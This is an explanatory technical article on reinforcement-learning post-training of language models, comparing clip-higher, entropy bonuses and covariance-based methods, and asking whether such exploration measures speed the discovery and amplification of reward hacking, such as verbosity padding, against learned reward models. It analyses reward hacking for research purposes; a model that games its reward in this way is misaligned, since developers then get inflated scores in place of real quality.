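# Clip-higher, entropy bonuses and other exploration measures when the reward is a learned model

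## The training loop, the two kinds of reward, and the question

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score often comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. Essays, advice and conversation can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model to score them.

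Training of this kind tends to make a model settle on a few ways of answering and stop producing others, including some that might have scored better. Researchers counter this with exploration measures, which keep the outputs varied for longer. Two well-known ones are "clip-higher", which loosens a limit on how fast an unlikely word may become likely, and the entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favours uncertainty. Both are familiar in training on maths and code, but their effects are much less settled when a fallible model produces the score.

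### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. At each training step, the policy samples several responses, called *rollouts*, for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. In *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for competition maths from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, each step used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 responses. Each response scored +1 if its answer matched the reference answer and −1 if it didn't.

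A raw score is a poor guide to what should change. If all 16 rollouts are right, a +1 gives no reason to prefer one over another. The algorithm therefore converts scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better a rollout did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a separate network to supply the expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network and compares each rollout's score R_i with the scores in its own group of G rollouts:

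$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four rollouts is right and the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token (a word or a piece of one) receives the advantage of its rollout.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a judge scores four essays 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, and the first is ahead only because of a flattering opening line. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so a 0.02 difference in score pushes the policy exactly as hard as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Real scores rarely tie like this, but the division removes their scale in any case.

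The update itself works on one quantity per token. For token t of rollout i it is

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The algorithm adjusts the model's weights θ to maximize the objective, which is J averaged first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. Here q is the prompt, o_{i,t} is the token, and o_{i,<t} is the part of the rollout before it. The probability ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy π_θ divided by its probability under the sampling policy π_old. If a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled and has 0.12 now, ρ is 1.2. The last term, weighted by β, is the KL penalty, discussed below.

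The clip is the part that matters most for exploration. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it so that the algorithm could make several updates from one batch without wrecking the policy. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective goes flat once ρ passes 1.2, so making that token even more likely doesn't increase the objective. With a negative advantage, it goes flat below 0.8. The minimum makes this one-sided, so if an update has pushed a token the wrong way, the full gradient remains and pulls it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

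According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself, so updates aimed at other tokens can still push a token's ratio past the clipping limit. Clipping also has no effect until the weights have changed. The recipe in *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, but *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so ρ was exactly 1 for every token and clipping had no effect.

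### Verifiable and learned rewards

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed procedure: compare the answer with a reference, or compile the program and run the tests. The developers of *DAPO* went to some trouble to keep theirs simple. They had a language model rewrite maths problems so that every answer was an integer, because rules for reading formulas make mistakes. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a division of labour, with rules wherever rules can settle the matter, since they resist manipulation, and a reward model for creative writing and the like. For the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company left neural reward models out altogether, because it had found them open to hacking in large runs. ("Resist" is about right for the rules. A test suite with gaps will pass some bad programs too.)

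A *learned reward* comes from a trained or prompted model, and three kinds matter here.

The oldest is the preference reward model. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, swaps its output layer for one that gives a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and fits that number to the annotators' choices. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that annotators prefer response y_w to response y_l depends only on the gap between their scores:

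$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the two responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of the responses annotators preferred relative to those they rejected.

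Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and nothing in the loss sets a maximum. When every rollout in a group is correct, a verifiable reward produces zero advantages, and the reward on that prompt stops changing the policy. Scores from a reward model, by contrast, almost never tie, so they keep changing the policy for as long as training runs, whether or not anything is left to improve.

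An example in the same survey shows where exploits come from. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was accurate but also longer, more hedged and more polite. A single comparison can't separate accuracy from those other features. Many thousands of pairs reduce the confusion but don't remove it, particularly if annotators do tend to prefer longer answers.

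The next kind is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or compare two. It needs no preference data of its own, but it has biases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-preference bias, where the judge favours its own output, and position bias, where the order of the candidates affects the verdict. A rubric judge is an LLM judge that marks a response against written criteria, such as whether it mentions the drug interaction or advises seeing a doctor, and the marks add up to the score. Narrow criteria leave less room for taste, but a model still decides whether the response meets each one.

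All three kinds share a weakness that Pan and colleagues attribute to the number of possible responses. This number grows exponentially with length, so a reward model sees almost none of the possible responses during training. As the policy changes, it writes text increasingly unlike the reward model's training examples, and the scores rely more on extrapolation.

The two kinds of reward differ in what produces the score, not in the subject or the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* trained on maths problems but used a learned reward model for scoring. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1 went through one phase of GRPO with rule-based rewards only and a later one that added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. Both phases used the same optimiser with the same clip.

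### Entropy, and distance from the starting model

Before each token the policy assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution measures how undecided it is:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

With four possible tokens at 0.25 each, H is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.17. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 for the first distribution and about 1.2 for the second. *Token entropy* is the average of H over the positions in the policy's rollouts, and *entropy collapse* is a rapid fall of that average towards zero. *DAPO* reports entropy collapse in initial runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, where the responses in some groups became nearly identical. This hurts a group-based method because identical responses get identical scores and therefore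 zero advantage.

Token entropy only partly measures *response diversity*, the degree to which whole answers differ in content or approach. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose algebra or geometry at one early token and is almost certain of each of the thousand tokens after it. Its average entropy is close to zero, even though half its solutions use algebra and half use geometry. A policy can also be uncertain about every adjective, which raises its entropy, and still write essentially the same essay each time.

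The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Entropy and KL divergence from the reference measure different things. Suppose the reference puts 0.97 on the first of four possible tokens and the trained policy puts 0.97 on the second, with 0.01 on each of the rest in both cases. The entropy is 0.17 nats before and after, but the KL divergence is 4.39 nats, which is very large for a single token. A policy's entropy can therefore stay constant while the policy moves far from the reference, so an exploration measure that maintains entropy does not by itself keep the policy near its start.

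The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. Developers who use PPO on human preferences usually subtract it from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the objective, and *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight β of 0.04. The clip can't replace this penalty because it compares the policy only with the version that sampled the current batch. That comparison restarts at every step, so many small permitted moves can add up to any distance.

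The *DAPO* recipe, which popularised clip-higher, also drops the KL penalty, on the argument that a model learning long chains of reasoning will end up far from its starting point anyway. That is reasonable enough with a verifiable reward, but a developer who copies the recipe for a learned reward both loosens the upper clip and removes the KL penalty. This could happen in practice. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which concerns writing tasks that no rule can mark, sets out the same objective, with the looser upper clip and no KL term.

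### Proxy reward, gold reward, and the curve between them

The *proxy reward* is the score that drives training. The *gold reward* is a better measure of quality that the experimenter holds back for evaluation, such as careful human ratings or a much stronger reward model. An *exploit* is a feature of a response that raises the proxy without raising quality. *Reward hacking* is the policy's growing use of exploits. It results in *over-optimisation*, where the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. The standard example of an exploit is padding, and *ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice.

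The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring it precisely with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score throughout. That score was the gold reward by definition, so it was known exactly and cost almost nothing to query.

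They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose with distance from the starting policy and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). α sets the early gains and β the rate at which they turn into losses. A little calculus on the formula puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward is back where it began at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, while α barely moved, so a better reward model bought a later and higher peak. The size of the policy mattered less than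 one might think. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, which surprised many people who thought of the penalty as the main defence. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve rather than moving it to a better one, an effect they described as "akin to early stopping". At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They warned that the finding might be sensitive to the training settings, and they left most of PPO's settings at their defaults, so it may not hold more generally.

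They also cautioned against treating KL as a universal measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can change in ways unrelated to either reward, which adds KL but does no harm, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. This matters for exploration measures because a run with clip-higher may end up further from its starting model than a run without it, and that alone does not settle whether it has hacked the reward more.

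The shape of the curve has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They concluded that the KL budget, or how far a policy can safely go, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data allows only about 2.3 extra nats. But they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and ran no reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't cover a policy that finds something new halfway through training.

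### The question

Exploration measures are meant to help with that. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) explains that a looser upper clip is appealing because it lets the algorithm reinforce a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test, with a large update. But the algorithm uses only the score, so when a reward model replaces the tests, it can't distinguish a rare response that scores well because it is good from one that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. A measure that helps a policy find rare correct solutions may also help it find rare exploits.

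*Discovery* is the first time an exploit appears in a rollout during training, and *amplification* is the later growth in its frequency. To use invented numbers, if an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, a step of 8,192 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing it at least once. If the chance per rollout rises to 1 in 10,000, that figure becomes 56%. Modest changes in the far tail of the distribution, where exploration measures have much of their effect, can therefore decide whether an exploit appears soon or never. Amplification then starts strongly, because GRPO gives its largest advantages to rollouts that are the only high scorers in their group. In a group of 16, a single high scorer among otherwise equal rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

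One early result suggests that the worry has some substance. *ODIN* varied PPO's clip limit, ε, while training against a preference reward model, to test whether a tight clip would curb hacking by keeping the policy from becoming over-confident about samples that happened to score well. Smaller values of ε improved the trade-off between judged quality and length by around 2.5 points on the paper's win score, but the pattern became unclear once *ODIN* also capped the reward. The experiments also moved the upper and lower limits together, whereas clip-higher moves only the upper one, so the result is only indirect evidence about clip-higher.

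Exploration measures may speed up the discovery of exploits, because whatever helps rare good answers get sampled and spread will also help rare bad answers that score well. They may instead protect against over-optimisation, because a policy that stays varied is slower to concentrate all its probability on the first flaw it finds. Or they may matter little compared with the reward and the starting model, which together determine what exploits exist and how often the policy would find them anyway. Few researchers have argued these positions against each other, and the case for each has to rely on experiments designed for related questions.

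## What clip-higher, entropy bonuses and related measures do to a policy

Clip-higher changes one number in the training objective. Ordinary PPO and GRPO use the same ε on both sides of the clip. *DAPO* uses two limits, ε_low and ε_high, and makes the upper one looser. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each token then contributes this much to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{i,t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i>0 \text{ and } \rho_{i,t}>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{if } A_i<0 \text{ and } \rho_{i,t}<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\\ \rho_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

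The first line is the upper clip and the second is the lower clip.

Both clip limits apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the absolute change they allow depends on the old probability. With ε_high at 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, and with *DAPO*'s setting of 0.28 it can rise to about 0.0128. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the 0.2 limit, and probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upper clip never affects it. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

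The extra 0.0008 is small, but the limits compound across batches. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.01, appears in a high-scoring rollout in every batch, and rises exactly to its limit each time. It passes 0.5 after 22 batches with the tighter limit and after 16 with the looser one. These counts are the same whether the rollout was good or the reward model overrated it.

*DAPO* kept ε_low at 0.2, arguing that a higher value would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and shrink the range of responses the policy can sample.

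Like the ordinary clip, clip-higher has no effect when a developer makes only one update per batch. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba, with one, two and four updates per batch. With both clip limits at 0.2, entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 with one update, even though the clip could not act, and to about 0.02 with two or four. With ε_high at 0.28, extra updates made entropy rise faster. The number of updates per batch therefore matters as much as the clip range, and a description of a recipe is incomplete without both.

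*DAPO*'s evidence that clip-higher improves accuracy is thinner than its popularity suggests. The recipe started from plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 30 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, and added one technique at a time. Ignoring the loss on truncated responses brought the score to 36, clip-higher to 38, a graded penalty for excessive length to 41, and averaging the loss over tokens rather than responses to 42. Discarding prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, and sampling more until the batch was full, then brought it to 50. Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, but each technique came on top of the earlier ones, so its contribution alone, or in another order, is anyone's guess. (The filter that contributed most would do almost nothing with a reward model, whose scores hardly ever tie.)

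### Why entropy falls, and two methods built on the answer

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explained the fall with a covariance. For a small update of size η,

$$H(\pi_{\text{new}})-H(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

When high advantages go mostly to responses that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If unlikely responses do better, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

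A policy with two possible responses, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.325. If the likely response has an advantage of +1 and the unlikely one −1, the covariance is 0.396, and with η at 0.1 the formula gives a fall in entropy of 0.040. The actual update moves the probabilities to 0.917 and 0.083 and the entropy to 0.287, a fall of 0.038. If the advantages are swapped, entropy rises by about the same amount.

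In maths training, the covariance stays mostly positive throughout, because a competent model's usual answers are right more often than its unusual ones. With a learned reward, the sign depends on whether the reward model gives higher scores to the answers the policy already tends to produce. A preference model that scored an unusual format highly would raise entropy for a while, whether or not the format improved the answers.

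Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that links entropy H to benchmark performance R:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If the curve holds, performance R rises as entropy falls, reaching its maximum of b − a at H = 0. Cui and colleagues found that, across eleven models from four families, policies lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their performance gain in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training. Coefficients fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 to within about 1%.

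Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. A token's contribution is its log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by its advantage minus the batch average. With the original settings, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reproduces, Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens whose contribution is between 1 and 5, up to one in every 5,000 tokens in the batch, and removes their gradient. KL-Cov instead ranks all the tokens by contribution and penalizes the top few for moving away from the policy that sampled the batch. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives the usual settings as the top 0.02% of tokens and a penalty weight of 1. Because the penalty is measured from the sampling policy, KL-Cov no more keeps a model near its starting point than the clip does.

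The results below come from *Recipe* (2025), a page by Cui and colleagues in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library. The averages cover seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
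| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The averages are not plain means of the seven scores. Plain means would put clip-higher 0.8 points above GRPO at 7B and 1.3 points above it at 32B, though the order at 32B is the same with either kind of average. At 32B, clip-higher added almost 14 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems, but lost 7 on the easier MATH-500.

The covariance formula has its critics. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, object that the estimate assumes uniform entropy across the prompts in a batch, which real batches rarely have. Cui and colleagues had reported that the covariance and the actual changes in entropy matched. When Hao and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes during GRPO training on three models, the rank correlation for the covariance estimate was between 0.04 and 0.08. Their own formula managed between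 0.61 and 0.72. It works token by token. The effect of an update on the entropy at one position is proportional to the advantage multiplied by

$$\delta=-\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)$$

where π is the token's probability and H the entropy at that position. The sign changes where π equals e^{−H}, which is 1 divided by the effective number of choices. With four equally likely tokens the threshold is 0.25. With one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 it is about 0.85. Rewarding a token above the threshold lowers entropy, as does penalising one below it. Rewarding a token below the threshold or penalising one above it raises entropy.

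Clip-higher fits this account well. Hao and colleagues found that the tokens clipped in the first ten steps of training were mostly unlikely ones. The upper clip therefore blocks many of the updates that would have raised entropy, and clip-higher lets them through by loosening that limit. Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy, because it lets through more of the penalties on unlikely tokens.

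The formula contains the advantage and the probabilities but no term for quality. An exploit that begins as a rare choice should therefore raise entropy as it spreads, and start to lower it only after it has passed the threshold and become a common choice. This is an inference from the algebra that nobody seems to have checked on a hacked run. If it is right, hacking can be under way even when entropy is steady or rising.

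### Entropy bonuses and entropy-shaped advantages

The entropy bonus is the older and simpler measure. It adds αH to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

An entropy bonus rewards any uncertainty, whether or not it is useful. Suppose a policy puts 0.99 on one token. If the other 0.01 goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the entropy is 0.171, about three times as much. A policy that scattered probability this way at every position would put about ten irrelevant tokens into each thousand-token answer. A correctness check would penalize most of those answers, which limits the bonus's effect, but the balance between the penalty and the bonus is easily upset.

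Developers find the entropy coefficient α hard to set. Jin and colleagues write that a large coefficient makes entropy rise sharply, while a small one has no effect. Cui and colleagues found that neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty stopped entropy collapse without drawbacks. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a run with an entropy bonus was steady until about step 1,500, when its entropy spiked.

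An adaptive version applies the bonus only while entropy is below a target, raising the coefficient slightly at each step. Above the target, the bonus is off and the coefficient shrinks. Jin and colleagues set the target at the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell sharply, recovered and then hovered around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the run without a bonus. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the exponential curve, in which performance improves only as entropy falls.

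Before training, the model gave its correct answers a higher average probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident overall, but its confidence became less informative. A bonus with α at 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this effect, while a coefficient of −0.001, which rewards the policy for being certain, made it worse. Overconfidence in wrong answers would also matter with a flawed judge, and part of the case for using the bonus to protect against over-optimisation depends on this, but these runs had a verifiable reward.

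*Reasoning with Exploration* uses entropy-shaped advantages. It gives a token a larger advantage if the policy was uncertain when choosing it, on the theory that solutions branch at uncertain positions. The policy then learns faster at those positions and gradually becomes more confident there, whereas an entropy bonus rewards uncertainty itself.

Papers disagree on whether this preserves entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports no collapse in its runs. Hao and colleagues tested that method and a similar one called GTPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and once entropy began to fall, both lost it faster than plain GRPO. They explain this with a formula in which updates at high-entropy positions change entropy most, so enlarging those updates speeds up any rise or fall already under way. Jin and colleagues also found that the shaped advantage made the collapse worse, but the method still had one of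 the best average scores in their comparison, which suggests that it helps for some reason other than exploration.

Developers can also raise the sampling temperature used to generate rollouts. Temperatures above 1 flatten the policy's distribution, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) proves that, for a simple policy-gradient method, training on samples drawn above temperature 1 raises entropy relative to ordinary sampling, while training on samples drawn below 1 lowers it. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) adds that the effect depends on the score, with successful high-temperature samples slowing or reversing the fall in entropy and failed ones having the opposite effect. This agrees with the token-level formula, since a high temperature produces more unlikely tokens.

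Raising the temperature immediately changes what the policy samples, so it affects which exploits the policy discovers. Clip-higher and the shaped advantages act only on what the policy has already sampled, so they first affect how much those exploits are amplified. They affect discovery later, when the updated policy samples differently. An entropy bonus has some effect on both discovery and amplification.

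### Clipping when the reward carries no information

The cleanest way to see what a clip does by itself is to remove the signal. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training in which the advantages are random, symmetric around zero, and unrelated to the response. To first order, the rewards themselves then have no average effect on entropy, and only the clip's contribution remains. For one of the two idealised algorithms they studied, it is

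$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big[p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi\mid\text{lower}]-H\big)-q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi\mid\text{upper}]-H\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the probability that a token is beyond the lower limit, q is the probability that it is beyond the upper limit, and c is a positive constant. −log π is large for unlikely tokens, and its average over the policy is H. If the tokens beyond the limits are less likely than average, both inner brackets are positive, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it. This happens because the lower clip stops the probability of unlikely tokens from falling further, while the upper clip stops it from rising.

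The result assumes that the policy gives one token nearly all the probability at each position. Park and colleagues checked this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model training on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions at the start of training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a model with random initial weights, whose distribution is nearly uniform, the bias disappeared and entropy stayed roughly constant. The proof covers only a single step from a single sample in a simplified model, so the experiments provide much of the evidence.

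With coin-flip rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, tightening either limit strengthened its predicted effect. With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper clip had the larger effect and entropy fell. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models. In a more controlled test, with real rewards and the optimiser developers use in practice, Park and colleagues copied a 3-billion-parameter model after its first update and gave each copy the same second update with different clips switched on. In that single update, adding the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and adding the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. Because the two clips have opposite effects and *ODIN* moved both, its result on length hacking can't be credited to either one.

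Over a whole run with real maths rewards, changes to clipping moved entropy in the same directions, but the reward also affected it. Removing the upper clip kept entropy higher than in the ordinary run, but entropy still fell, whereas with random rewards it had risen. Clip-higher can therefore slow the fall in entropy that a correct reward causes, but it doesn't always stop it.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the extra entropy helped the model solve problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each setting and gave it 32 attempts at each problem. Mean@32 is the average accuracy over the attempts, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one right answer. Removing the upper clip raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while mean@32 barely changed (38.2% against 38.0%). Removing the lower clip reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and mean@32 to 35.6%, though variation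 between runs could account for part of the drop.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier finding that Qwen's maths models improve on the MATH-500 benchmark even when a coin flip decides each reward. Earlier work had attributed the improvement to the upper clip. A limit on the probability ratio lets a likely token's probability rise by more in absolute terms than an unlikely token's, so the clip might strengthen habits that were already good, or answers that the model had memorised.

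Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without the clip. Entropy fell with the clip and rose without it. Accuracy often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it, so the clip can't be producing the gains. Lower entropy, which Park and colleagues had suggested was the main effect of random rewards, can't be producing them either, because accuracy rose in runs where entropy also rose. On a harder training set, the clipped run lost entropy and ended up with a worse policy.

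Random advantages have zero covariance with anything, so the covariance formula predicts that entropy stays constant here. That prediction is wrong because the formula leaves out both the clip and the second-order effects of an update. Chen and colleagues calculated the second-order effects without a clip and found that random rewards lower entropy in an evenly balanced policy and raise it in a skewed one. With two choices, entropy rises once one of them has a probability above 0.824, and a language model's top token is usually above that.

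The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs. That was enough to change whether entropy rose or fell, although by Chen and colleagues' calculation the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times larger than the clip's correction. The clip also served its original purpose of keeping training stable. A distilled Llama model trained without it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps, but then its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

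They attribute the gains to random rewards doing less harm to a strong model. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the correct rollouts' expected loss of advantage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This explains why strong models suffer less, and perhaps why their accuracy is steadier, but it is less clear why they should gain.

These experiments matter for learned rewards because a reward model, unlike an answer check, still produces full-sized advantages when every rollout in a group is equally good. If the score differences are mostly noise, the policy is in something like the coin-flip regime on that prompt. An ordinary clip should then make the policy more certain of what it already does, and clip-higher should weaken or reverse that effect. The comparison is limited because real reward models have systematic preferences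 as well as noise, and neither team tested one.

### What the measures gain on maths and code

Jin and colleagues tested most of these measures on the same model, data and benchmarks. Avg@64 and pass@64 are the metrics defined above, computed with 64 attempts and averaged over five maths benchmarks. The models trained only on maths, and the code column gives their avg@64 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

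| Training, from Jin and colleagues | Entropy | Maths avg@64 | Maths pass@64 | Code avg@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| No clip | 0.07 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 9.4 |
| Adaptive bonus, target at starting entropy | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
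| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
| Entropy-shaped advantage | 0.02 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |
| Random removal of some rewarded tokens | 0.06 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 8.8 |

None of this changes average accuracy much. Across all the trained models in the study, entropy varied about sixtyfold, from 0.015 to 0.88, while average maths accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Jin and colleagues did not find the gains of several points that Cui and colleagues reported for their methods. Both teams trained on the same maths problems but started from different models, and the largest earlier gains were at 32 billion parameters, a size that Jin and colleagues did not test.

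Pass@64 did improve, by 2.5 points with clip-higher and 4.5 with Clip-Cov, compared with GRPO using four updates per batch. These margins aren't large, since one extra AIME problem moves the average by 0.7 points. Clip-higher's gain is also less convincing because plain GRPO with one update per batch did slightly better on pass@64 without any help from clipping. The random-removal row raises a similar doubt about Clip-Cov, since dropping the gradient of a few rewarded tokens without regard to their covariance matched Clip-Cov on average accuracy, though not on pass@64.

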